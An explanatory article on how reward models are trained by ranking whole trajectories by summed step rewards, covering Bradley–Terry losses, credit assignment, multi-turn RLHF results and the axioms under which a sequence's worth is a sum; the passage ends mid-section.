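# Ranking whole sequences by the sum of their step rewards: when it is justified and what it does to credit assignment

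## Step rewards, returns and learning from ranked sequences

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act, with numerical rewards as its measure of success. Traditionally, an engineer writes the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. For example, it is hard to say how many points a robot should earn for each arm movement while scrambling an egg. But most people can watch two attempts and say which they prefer. Researchers use such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network used in place of a hand-written reward function.

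In the common method, a network assigns a reward to each step, but training compares only whole sequences. It adds up the rewards in each sequence and adjusts the network so that the sequence people preferred has the higher total. This raises the questions of whether the total is the right thing to compare and how much we can infer from it about the individual steps.

### The vocabulary, on one small task

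A robot has to carry a full cup across a room to a table, with a chair in the way. Its *state* at any moment is its position, the chair's position and the amount of water in the cup. It chooses an *action*, such as turning left or rolling forward, and ends up in a new state. A *step* is one decision together with its immediate result. For a language model, a step may be a token (a word or a piece of one), a line of reasoning or a turn of conversation. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives every action a probability in each state. A *trajectory* is all the steps from the start of the task to its end, and a *segment* is a series of consecutive steps within a trajectory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines these terms using the usual framework of a Markov decision process, where the probability of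 each next state depends only on the present state and action.

The *step reward* is the number that a reward function gives to a single step. Suppose the crossing takes three steps. On trajectory A the robot goes round the chair (−1, since the detour costs time), reaches the table (0) and sets down a full cup (+4). On trajectory B it squeezes straight past the chair and jolts the cup (+1, since it gains ground), reaches the table (+1) and sets down a cup that has lost half its water (−1). The *return* is the sum of the step rewards over the trajectory:

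R(A) = −1 + 0 + 4 = 3

R(B) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1

The sum of the step rewards over a segment is called its *partial return*. The partial return is −1 for the first two steps of A and 2 for the first two steps of B.

Many definitions of return include *discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives h steps after the start by γʰ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, A's return falls to 2.24 and B's rises slightly to 1.09. When γ is below about 0.74, B's return is higher than A's, because A earns its points at the end. A claim about which behaviour is better therefore depends on the choice of γ. From here on, γ is 1 unless it appears in a formula.

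Three further quantities look forward from a state. The *value* of a state s is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy π:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. The *Q-value* is the same expectation with the first action fixed:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

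And the *advantage* is the difference between them, or how much better an action is than what the policy does on average from that state:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the robot's policy is to go round the chair half the time and squeeze past it the other half, and each choice leads to the same later rewards as above, the detour has a Q-value of 3, the squeeze has a Q-value of 1, and the starting state has a value of 2. The detour's advantage is therefore +1 and the squeeze's is −1, but their step rewards are −1 and +1 respectively. A step reward includes only the immediate gain or loss, so it can have the opposite sign to the advantage.

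### How comparisons train a reward model

In the case that matters here, the step rewards are unknown, and the only data are recordings of behaviour and people's opinions of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and let them choose the better clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The reward model, a function that takes one state and one action and returns one number, has to be learned from such answers.

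The bridge is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every item in a contest has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Strengths have to be positive, and a network's outputs need not be, so the usual move is to write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, works through the algebra: divide top and bottom by the first exponential, and only the difference of the scores remains. With returns as the scores,

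P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. For the two cups the difference is 2, and sigmoid(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. If the returns are right, roughly seven raters in eight should prefer A. Returns of 10 and 8 would give the same figure. Christiano and colleagues compare the arrangement to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points likewise gives the odds of a win.

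Training then goes as follows. The network scores every step of both sequences separately. The program adds up each set of scores, puts the difference through the sigmoid, and measures how badly the resulting probability fits the rater's answer. The measure is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

The label y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B; some versions enter a tie as one half. If the network predicts 0.88 for A and the rater chose A, the loss is about 0.13. If the rater chose B, the loss is about 2.13 and the update is much larger. The update raises the step scores in the preferred sequence and lowers those in the other. Because the return is a plain sum, a single comparison pushes every step score in the preferred sequence equally hard. Any differences the network learns between those steps must come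 from how it generalises and from other comparisons, where similar steps appear alongside different steps.

In their 2017 model, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answered at random, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is easy. This would lower the 0.88 to 0.84, and it caps every prediction at 0.95. They also averaged several networks, and they shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, since comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. They applied no discount within a clip, which they noted amounts to treating the rater as indifferent to when things happen in it.

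Once the reward model fits the comparisons, it scores each step the agent takes, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high total score, without ranking anything. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained to compare trajectories but then used to train an agent, and that this mismatch may make the policy worse.

### Where the method comes from

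Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers of 2011. A year later, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, proposed the query format that later work adopted, in which an expert sees two short runs from the same starting state and says which one looks more like the desired behaviour. Their model already summed over steps, but it added up distances, measuring at each step how far the run was from what an unknown target policy would have done. The experts in their experiments were programs that answered according to this model, so the results show that the inference works if experts answer as the model assumes, but they give no evidence about people.

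Christiano and colleagues replaced the distances with learned rewards, dropped the common starting state and used human raters. In a set of simulated robotics tasks, their agents performed nearly as well with 700 human comparisons per task as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

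Two years later, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) applied the same loss to ranked demonstrations in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes a handful of mediocre demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, and trains a network to score single states so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher totals. It often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration in its training data. In the robot experiments, though, the ranking came from the true returns, which are themselves sums of rewards. These experiments are therefore a good test of the learning procedure, but they don't test whether people rank sequences by summed reward.

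The method became simpler with language models, because the reward model gives the whole response one score and there are no step rewards to add up. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model reads the prompt and the full response, and its loss is again the logarithm of a sigmoid of a difference. In the standard construction, as Lambert describes it, a small extra layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into the score. The reinforcement learning that followed treated the exchange as a task one step long, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response and collects its reward, so the return is a sum with one term. A separate penalty on each token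 kept the model from drifting too far from where it began.

Their figures also show why the model of the rater needs to be probabilistic. Contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, so no reward function can match every label.

Outside language models, the summed form remains the default. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that people tend to prefer the trajectory with more total reward the "standard formulation". They say most methods follow it closely, only reducing the number of labels needed or improving policy learning. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026), both on robot learning from preferences, set out the same sum over the segment and the same Bradley–Terry step. *SP3O* (2026) likewise attributes the undiscounted partial return to most existing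 work, but moves towards regret, which measures how much return the decisions in a segment gave up.

Even some papers that set out to replace part of the recipe keep the sum of step rewards as the *ranking criterion*, the quantity by which the model orders two pieces of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss with a smoothed measure of rank agreement, but still compute it from a difference of returns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaces pairwise comparisons with ratings of single trajectories as, say, bad, neutral or good. The program adds up each trajectory's predicted step rewards, with a discount, and ranks the totals. The loss then compares these ranks with the ratings.

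### What people label and what the model scores

*Outcome supervision* gives one label or comparison for the whole sequence, such as "A beats B" or "the final answer is wrong", while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes the difference. The learner sees every state and action in both cases, but it sees the true reward of each step under process supervision and only the total under outcome supervision. Comparisons between whole trajectories extend the outcome case and provide less information, since the learner gets the order of two totals without the totals themselves.

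A model trained on judgements of whole sequences can still score single steps. In the method described above, Christiano and colleagues' raters judged clips, while the model scored single pairs of observation and action. The gap between what is ranked and what is scored is wider in T-REX. Its ranking applies to whole demonstrations, which are 1,000 steps long in the robot tasks. The training pairs are random 50-step excerpts that inherit their labels from that ranking, and the network scores one state at a time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes how this helps with learning from stored data. A model fitted to segment comparisons assigns a reward to each transition in the dataset, which can then be used with any standard algorithm for learning from recorded behaviour.

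The names used in the literature on mathematical reasoning can cause the same confusion. An *outcome reward model*, in the usage that Lambert follows, is trained on one label per solution, correct or incorrect, but outputs a probability of correctness at every token. Training copies the solution's label to all of its tokens. A *process reward model* is trained to score individual steps, usually from labels on those steps. The labels can come from elsewhere, however, so *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* distinguishes the two kinds of model from the two kinds of supervision. Conversely, in one arm of the experiments in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a large process reward model supplied the labels for outcome supervision of smaller models.

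The more recent *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step scores. A language model writes out its thoughts about a solution and then predicts whether the solution is correct, and its reward depends only on that prediction. The thoughts still come to include judgments of individual steps, because checking the steps helps the model predict correctly.

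Step rewards learned from whole-sequence labels are inferences that no rater has confirmed. A person who prefers A to B has endorsed the careful crossing as a whole. Step rewards of −1, 0 and 4 fit that preference as well as 1, 1 and 1 do, because both sets sum to 3.

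## Why sequences are ranked by their totals

The argument against asking people about single steps starts from what makes a policy good. Such questions may seem simpler because comparisons of whole sequences only loosely determine the step rewards.

### The argument

1. A policy is as good as its expected return, the average total reward of the trajectories it produces.
2. The reward for a step covers only its immediate result. It leaves out how the step changes the rewards available later.
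3. Ordering behaviour by step reward can therefore reverse the order by performance.
4. The return of a trajectory includes the later rewards, and its average is the quantity that measures a policy in premise 1.
5. Therefore the return is the right quantity for ranking trajectories.

Premise 1 is the standard objective of reinforcement learning, J(π) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a trajectory produced by following the policy π. Work on conversational assistants now uses the same objective. For assistants that complete a task over several turns, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) aims to maximize the expected return per conversation. This return may combine a reward for task success with penalties for demands on the user, such as effort and time.

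A numerical example illustrates Premise 3. Suppose a user makes a vague request. One assistant answers immediately, which pleases the user but leads to nothing useful afterward, and its three steps earn (5, 0, 0). Another first asks a question, which slightly annoys the user, but its later answers fit what the user wanted, and its steps earn (−1, 2, 8). The first assistant earns more at the first step, 5 against −1, but less in total, 5 against 9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who compare first steps prefer the first assistant with probability sigmoid(6), or 99.8 percent, while raters who compare totals prefer the second with probability sigmoid(4), or 98.2 percent.

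Ranking two sequences by how many steps each one wins ignores how large each win is. Suppose one robot gains ground twice and then falls down the stairs, earning (1, 1, −10), while another stands still and earns (0, 0, 0). The first robot wins two of the three steps, but its total is −8 and the other's is 0. The robots are also usually in different states after the first step, so comparing their rewards on the second step partly compares the situations they are in.

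Any increasing function of the return, such as its cube, would put two single trajectories in the same order. But it can change the order of policies, because they are compared by their averages. If one policy always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 9 with equal probability, the first has the higher average return, 5 against 4.5. If we square the returns before averaging, the second comes out ahead, with 40.5 against 25. A reward model therefore has to get the spacing between totals right as well as their order. The only information about spacing is how often raters choose one sequence over another, which the Bradley–Terry formula translates into a difference in return. If real raters don't follow that formula, the spacing will be wrong. A single trajectory can also do well by luck, which is one reason some researchers rank by regret instead.

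### What the argument leaves open

The argument rules out ranking behaviours by immediate reward, but a single step can still be judged by everything that follows from it. Judged this way, the assistant's opening question gets 9 and the quick answer gets 5, which is the correct order. These numbers are the Q-values of the two moves if the rest of the conversation always goes as described, and the moves' advantages would give the same order.

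A reward model could also learn from comparisons of single steps if raters could reliably say which of two steps has the higher immediate reward. It would learn the step rewards up to a constant, and the reinforcement learning algorithm would add them up. But when people are shown a single step, some may judge how good it looks in itself, while others may guess where it leads. If a rater credits each step with all the reward still to come, the steps of the sequence (−1, 2, 8) get scores of 9, 10 and 8. An algorithm that treats these scores as step rewards gets a total of 27 instead of 9, because it counts the 2 twice and the 8 three times. A rater who compares two whole sequences doesn't have to decide how much of the later reward to credit to each step.

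Christiano and colleagues tested single-step comparisons under conditions where this confusion couldn't arise. On their simulated robotics tasks, they cut the segments to one step and trained with 700 synthetic labels per task, averaging over five runs. A program labelled each pair by choosing the segment with the higher true reward, so every label was right about immediate reward. The results still differed greatly from those with longer clips, and they estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well with single frames. A likely reason is that a comparison of two steps covers much less behaviour than a comparison of two clips, so the network learns less from it. The experiment is therefore evidence that longer segments make better use of each label, but it doesn't test premise 3. They didn't repeat it on the Atari games, where the reward model needs several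 consecutive frames as its input.

Christiano and colleagues based their remarks on clip length on experience with human raters. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Raters spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly linearly with clip length, and Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that range. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people ranked whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. So the most practical length for a rater was longer than a step and much shorter than a whole trajectory, for reasons that have little to do with the numbered argument.

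### A test on teaching conversations

Conversations are a good test of the argument because a reply often can't be judged until the other person has reacted. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information for a good answer. People usually want a direct answer, but here it may be better to ask for details, and a rater can hardly know which is better without seeing what the user says next and what the chatbot does with it. The paper also mentions a seller who asks for too high a price, which may look like a mistake at the time but turn out to be part of a good bargaining strategy.

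For their main experiment, Shani and colleagues had Google's Gemini write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis, to a student. Each student had a preferred way of learning, which the teacher didn't know at the start. For example, a student might like class discussions and become anxious without them, while the teacher preferred to lecture. The researchers used these conversations to train two smaller language models to play the teacher and the student, then let the two talk to each other. They asked Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model at the time, which of two complete conversations was better. The instructions emphasised clear and enthusiastic teaching, and a student who felt free to ask questions and disagree.

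A reward model was trained on these judgements with the Bradley–Terry loss, and reinforcement learning then used its scores to improve the teacher. This is the multi-turn version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback here came from an AI. The reward model scored each finished conversation as a whole, so there were no turn scores to add up. The experiment therefore tests whether comparing whole conversations helps, not whether a sum is the right way to score them.

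Shani and colleagues compared this method with two single-turn baselines. In both, the teacher model produced two possible replies at each point in a conversation, and an AI judge chose between them. In the first baseline, the judge was given only the conversation so far and the two replies, and had to predict which reply would lead to a better interaction. Human raters often assess replies in longer conversations this way too. In the second baseline, the models continued the conversation from each reply to its end, and the judge compared the two completed conversations, so it had evidence of each reply's later effects.

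When the teacher models had 3 billion parameters, Gemini Ultra preferred the multi-turn version's conversations to the first baseline's in 82 percent of comparisons. When they had 770 million, it did so in only 55 percent. Each figure is based on 1,000 conversations and has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller lead is probably real, though slight. Gemini Ultra did not judge the second baseline. Flan-T5 XL, a cheaper judge used for a broader set of comparisons, preferred the multi-turn version to the first baseline 60 percent of the time and to the second 59 percent of the time.

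They suggest three explanations. First, the effect of one reply on a whole conversation is hard to predict, so a reward model trained on single turns is very inaccurate. Second, even a good estimate of what follows a reply goes out of date, because it assumes the teacher's behavior stays the same while training keeps changing it. Third, single-turn comparisons only compare replies to the same conversation. If that conversation took a bad direction three turns earlier, both replies may be poor, and the comparison won't show this because neither reply is compared with one from a conversation that went better.

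Shani and colleagues offer these as conjectures, and their results give little support to the first, that the judge couldn't foresee the consequences of a reply. If that were the main problem, showing the judge a continuation should have helped. But Flan-T5 XL chose the baseline with simulated continuations over the other baseline in 48.5 percent of cases, which is close to an even split. A simulated continuation is a noisy guide, so the result isn't conclusive, but it makes the other two explanations more interesting.

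The best teacher in the experiment came from a method without a reward model. The method uses a network that takes two complete conversations and predicts which one the judge will prefer. It trains the teacher to win these comparisons against conversations produced by a slightly altered copy of itself. With the 3-billion-parameter models, Gemini Ultra preferred this teacher's conversations to those of multi-turn RLHF in 86 percent of comparisons. Comparing whole conversations is therefore useful even without assuming that one number can express how good each conversation is.

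In a second task, a model played a car dealer and was scored by the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price averaged 58.4. Two other methods learned only from comparisons of whole conversations. The method without a reward model reached 58.6, and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Multi-turn RLHF did worse even though the labels came from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the prices, which should have suited its reward model.

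These results come from small 2024 models, in conversations between two programs. The same judge provided the training preferences and produced the 82 percent figure. Shani and colleagues reply that the goal was to score well with this judge, so human ratings would only have been a substitute for its ratings. That is a fair way to test the learning method, but it doesn't show whether human students would have noticed a difference.

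### Multi-turn training in 2025 and 2026

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) observe in *CollabLLM* that a higher sum of single-turn rewards need not mean a better conversation. An assistant may write a good introduction and a good conclusion on request and still leave the user with an incoherent article. They object to adding up ratings of how good each reply looks in isolation. Such a sum is the return in premise 1 only if the ratings are parts of what the user cares about.

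Their remedy is to score each reply by where it leads. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's score is the average quality of the conversations that result:

score of a reply = E[quality of the whole conversation | the conversation so far, including this reply]

Quality here combines task success with a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses at several details and provides code immediately, while another asks about those details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The forward-looking score was clearly higher for the question.

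On a document-editing task, Wu and colleagues trained some models with one of three immediate rewards and others with the forward-looking score, looking one, two or three turns ahead. The forward-looking models came closer to the target document, in shorter and more interactive conversations. This directly supports premise 3, though the users were simulated. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the new model than with the original, and people took 10.4 percent less time. But the original model had none of this training, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

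The argument also leaves room for this method, which judges single replies and does well because it counts their later effects. It resembles the second baseline of Shani and colleagues, which did poorly against whole-conversation training. But some versions of CollabLLM rerun the simulations with the current model during training, so the estimates don't go out of date in the way Shani and colleagues describe. Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with whole-conversation training on the same data, and it remains unclear which would do better.

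Training can also improve performance while lowering the quality of the average step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained language models on tasks that take many turns, rewarding only the trajectory as a whole. The reward came from an automatic check of the result, not a reward model. On a programming task, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331 during training, while the average step reward, the share of tests that the code passed at each turn, fell by 0.097. Choosing between the models by step reward would have favored the one from before training, which had the lower trajectory reward.

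Training on totals mainly taught the model to recover from errors. Zhu and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by putting the trained and original models in identical situations and comparing their next actions. On the programming task, the trained model's action was better in only 46.8 percent of situations, but this rose to 67.3 percent when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the decision. Starting from such mistakes, the trained model solved 38.5 percent of the tasks and the original model solved 22.9 percent.

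The pattern was similar on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The explanation must be different there, because Zhu and colleagues measured each move by its exact Q-value assuming perfect play afterwards, which already includes later effects. The trained model made the better move in only 42.8 percent of ordinary situations. A move that is second-best for a perfect player may suit a player that makes mistakes and knows how to recover, or the training may have made some moves worse.

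This kind of training lowers performance when turns are scarce. On the programming task, Zhu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model eight attempts per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. With the full ten turns per attempt, the trained model solved 59.0 percent and the original 48.3 percent. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 29.2 percent and the original 34.0 percent. A policy that maximises total reward over ten turns can be a poor choice for three. They improved the results by varying the turn limit at random during training, so that the model trained on the range of lengths it would meet in use. They still rewarded whole trajectories. The success rate with a quarter of the turns rose to 38.1 percent, the rate with all ten rose slightly to 61.2 percent, and step quality no longer declined.

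### When the immediate reward is enough

Premise 3 says that step rewards *can* give the wrong order. How often they do depends on how much a step affects later ones. Programming with feedback is a case where the effect may be small. The model writes a program, sees a test result and tries again, and however bad the last attempt was, the next one can be completely correct. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, call such a task one-step recoverable. In the version of the definition that later work uses, with step rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is

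−1 ≤ Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ≤ 0

where the asterisk means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The middle term is the advantage of an action under the optimal policy. It can never be positive, since no action beats the best one, and the lower limit means that the worst possible action costs no more than one turn's reward. The robot that falls down the stairs in the earlier example is in a different position, because no later step makes up for the fall.

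Jain and colleagues use recoverability to train a model by imitation. A second network, the verifier, scores single programs, and the model learns to write the highest-scoring program at each turn, whatever came before. They prove that the loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the number of turns T. Without recoverability it can grow with T², because an error can occur at any of the T turns and each can spoil up to T turns. The results were mixed when they compared this method with a baseline model trained on whole trajectories that ended in a correct program. With 8-billion-parameter models, the single-step method solved 62.3 percent of problems on one benchmark, against 57.7 for the baseline, and 57.9 percent on another, against 59.8. They didn't compare it with reinforcement learning on total rewards.

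Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *COBALT*. They first collect programming attempts of up to three turns from a reference model and cut them into partial trajectories. The model in training reads one of these and writes only the next program, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method raised the success rate of one 8-billion-parameter model by 9.0 points to 31.7 percent, and of another by 6.2 points to 38.5 percent. It also did better than two methods that used reinforcement learning over several turns.

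Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the shortcut's error. The true objective J is the expected total divided by T, or the average reward per turn in the situations that the trained model reaches. The shortcut averages over the situations that the reference model reached instead. Suppose the two models' choices never differ by more than η in any situation, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Then the probability of any event in a single turn differs by at most √(η/2). These differences can accumulate, so the situations drift apart at most in proportion to the number of turns, and the two objectives differ by no more than a multiple of T√η. With three turns and η = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With thirty turns, the same calculation gives 1.45, which is larger than the whole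 scale and so guarantees nothing. Step rewards can therefore safely approximate the total, which remains the standard, in short tasks where the model stays close to the reference.

Much of current practice still compares single turns, often for convenience. *InterMT* (2025), on conversations with text and images, describes both comparing candidate replies to the same history and comparing complete conversations that start from the same question. According to *MUSIC* (2025), the widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn, which makes it hard for a reward model to learn what a good conversation is. For agents that use software tools, the obstacle is that whole-trajectory rewards are often zero. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) combines a reward for completing the task with a reward for each tool call that exactly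 matches a known correct one, because very few of the model's trajectories succeed. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) shows that even where successes are common, a whole-trajectory reward points in the right direction only on average, and every routine turn adds noise to it.

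## When the worth of a sequence is the sum of its steps

Premise 1 of the argument measures a policy by its average total reward. This assumes that we can give each step in a sequence a value so that the values add up to the worth of the whole sequence. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assumption the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004 as the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Economists had already studied a similar question about consumption over time. In 2021 and 2022, three papers showed which preferences over sequences fit a sum of step rewards.

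### The conditions for a sum

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) shows that a few simple assumptions about preferences over infinite consumption programmes, with one item for each period, imply impatience. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) fixes technical gaps in the theory and expresses its intuitive part as two axioms.

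The first axiom is that a trade-off between today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what comes later. A diner who chooses fish for the next two days because the rest of the week is pasta, but would choose pasta if the rest were fish, breaks this axiom. The second, stationarity, is that if two programmes start with the same item, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which programme is preferred. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates this with apples: someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Many people don't, and Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity empirically the most critical of the conditions. Given some technical conditions, the two axioms hold exactly when a person ranks programmes by a discounted sum, with the same scoring function in every period.

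Trajectories are harder to handle than menus because chance affects what happens and some steps can't follow others. For example, a robot can't set down a cup on a table it hasn't reached. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) therefore adds a stronger condition to the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice under risk. In the table, an option is a trajectory or a lottery over trajectories.

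| Axiom | What it requires | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | We can rank any two options or call them equally good | Goals that we can't compare at all, as some people say of justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | The order of A and B stays the same if a coin toss might replace either with the same C | Limits on an average, such as a fuel allowance |
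| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities, where no gain in speed justifies even a tiny risk of injury |
| Additivity | The beginning of a trajectory changes neither the order of the possible continuations nor the size of the gaps between them | Steps that change how much later steps are worth |

The first four axioms give every trajectory a number, and we can compare policies by the averages of these numbers. We also need the fifth axiom to write each number as a sum of step rewards.

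Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, offer a more intuitive way to test for additivity. Suppose a coin toss will give you either a good day, worth 10, or a bad day, worth 2, and you have to put a chore before one of them. If values add up, your choice makes no difference, because you are equally likely to do the chore either way and it lowers the total by the same amount. Now suppose the chore is worth 0 in itself but leaves you tired, which halves the next day's value. Putting it before the good day lowers the average from 6 to 3.5, while putting it before the bad day lowers it only to 5.5. You now care where the chore goes, so your preferences aren't additive.

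Preferences like these may still satisfy a weaker condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call memorylessness. The past may change the size of the gaps between continuations but not their order. They prove that each step then needs two numbers, a reward r and a positive multiplier m:

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) · u(the rest)

The formula gives the plain sum if m is always 1 and ordinary discounting if m is always γ. Bowling and colleagues derive the same formula, with a multiplier between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step.

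A stronger condition than additivity holds when only the final state matters. A trajectory's worth is then the score of its last state minus the score of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and tennis as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance. For tasks like chess, a rater could compare the final states and ignore the steps that led to them.

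### Goals that don't fit a sum

Suppose a cleaning robot has two turns, cleans one room per turn, and should clean both rooms, A and B, in either order. Its state records only which turn it is. Let a₁ be the reward for cleaning A on the first turn, b₂ the reward for cleaning B on the second, and so on. The good trajectories total a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, and the bad ones, which clean the same room twice, total a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂. Each pair of totals adds up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so no choice of rewards can make both good trajectories score higher than both bad ones.

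This is a version of an example in Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where an agent has to take a different action in each of two states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. No single move is right or wrong, so a reward for single moves can't express the task. Bowling and colleagues show that preferences like those in the first example violate their version of additivity.

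Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, such a function existed for only some of the sets, and it existed less often when the acceptable policies were less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward function in polynomial time or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single function that works in all of them.

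Limits on averages cause a different problem. A delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A delivers 40 parcels with 10 litres, plan B delivers 60 with 12 litres, and plan C delivers none with 2 litres. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But suppose a daily coin toss decides between the chosen plan and C. Plan A then averages 20 parcels and 6 litres, and plan B averages 30 parcels and 7 litres. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such constraints can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

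They also discuss an agent that dislikes variation in its return. It receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its return is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it got first, its return is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance. But the agent has to remember the first result to follow this policy, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't make it the only optimal one.

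*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward can only express goals that we can compare and measure on a common scale, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. This matters for the choice of method, but the problems with the cleaning robot and the variance penalty can be solved more simply by adding information to the state. If the cleaning robot's state records which rooms are already clean, one point for each newly cleaned room expresses the task. In the variance example, the state has to include the first result.

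In fact, as Bowling and colleagues point out, any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms fit a sum if the step reward may depend on the whole history:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

When we add these differences, everything cancels except the worth of the whole sequence. So we assume very little by writing that worth as a sum. The stronger assumption in the usual method is that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action.

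### Sum, product or minimum

In some tasks, each step already has a natural score, and the question is how to combine the scores. The choice of *aggregation rule* can reverse the order of two sequences:

| Rule | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Better sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.8 | First |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 | Second |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | Second |

The mean gives the same order as the sum here because both sequences have three steps.

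A sum suits tasks where good steps make up for bad ones. If the scores are kilograms of fruit picked per hour, the first robot has picked more, and its poor last hour doesn't spoil the fruit from the first two. Time, fuel and money also add up this way.

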